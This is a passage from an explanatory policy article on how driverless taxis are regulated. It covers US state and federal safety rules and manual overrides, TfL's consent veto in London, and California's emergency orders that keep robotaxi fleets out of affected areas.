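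States generally can't set vehicle safety standards that conflict with federal ones, and the committee warned that this could affect the bill's requirement for a manual override in each car. Rules about how a company runs its fleet are less likely to conflict with federal law than rules about how it builds its cars.

London's system tries to divide the work in a similar way, with the national agency judging safety and TfL considering the effect on the city. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, has said that consent would depend on whether a service supports his transport strategy, according to OnLondon's *'Robocars' will have to obey London rules, says TfL chief Andy Lord*. That gives TfL a veto, but the London Assembly Transport Committee points out that TfL can use it only when a company applies, and wants TfL to have the licensing power itself. The veto may not cover every use, since a company could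 apply to run driverless deliveries without TfL's approval, according to *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis*, a local news report.

A single decision made before a driverless service starts is poorly suited to fireworks, floods and power cuts. Since July, emergency officials in California have been able to send a company an electronic order to keep its cars out of an area. These orders give fire crews the control they need for a few hours without letting every city write its own driving rules. They work only if the cars respond quickly, even when hundreds of them have stopped at traffic lights that have lost power.
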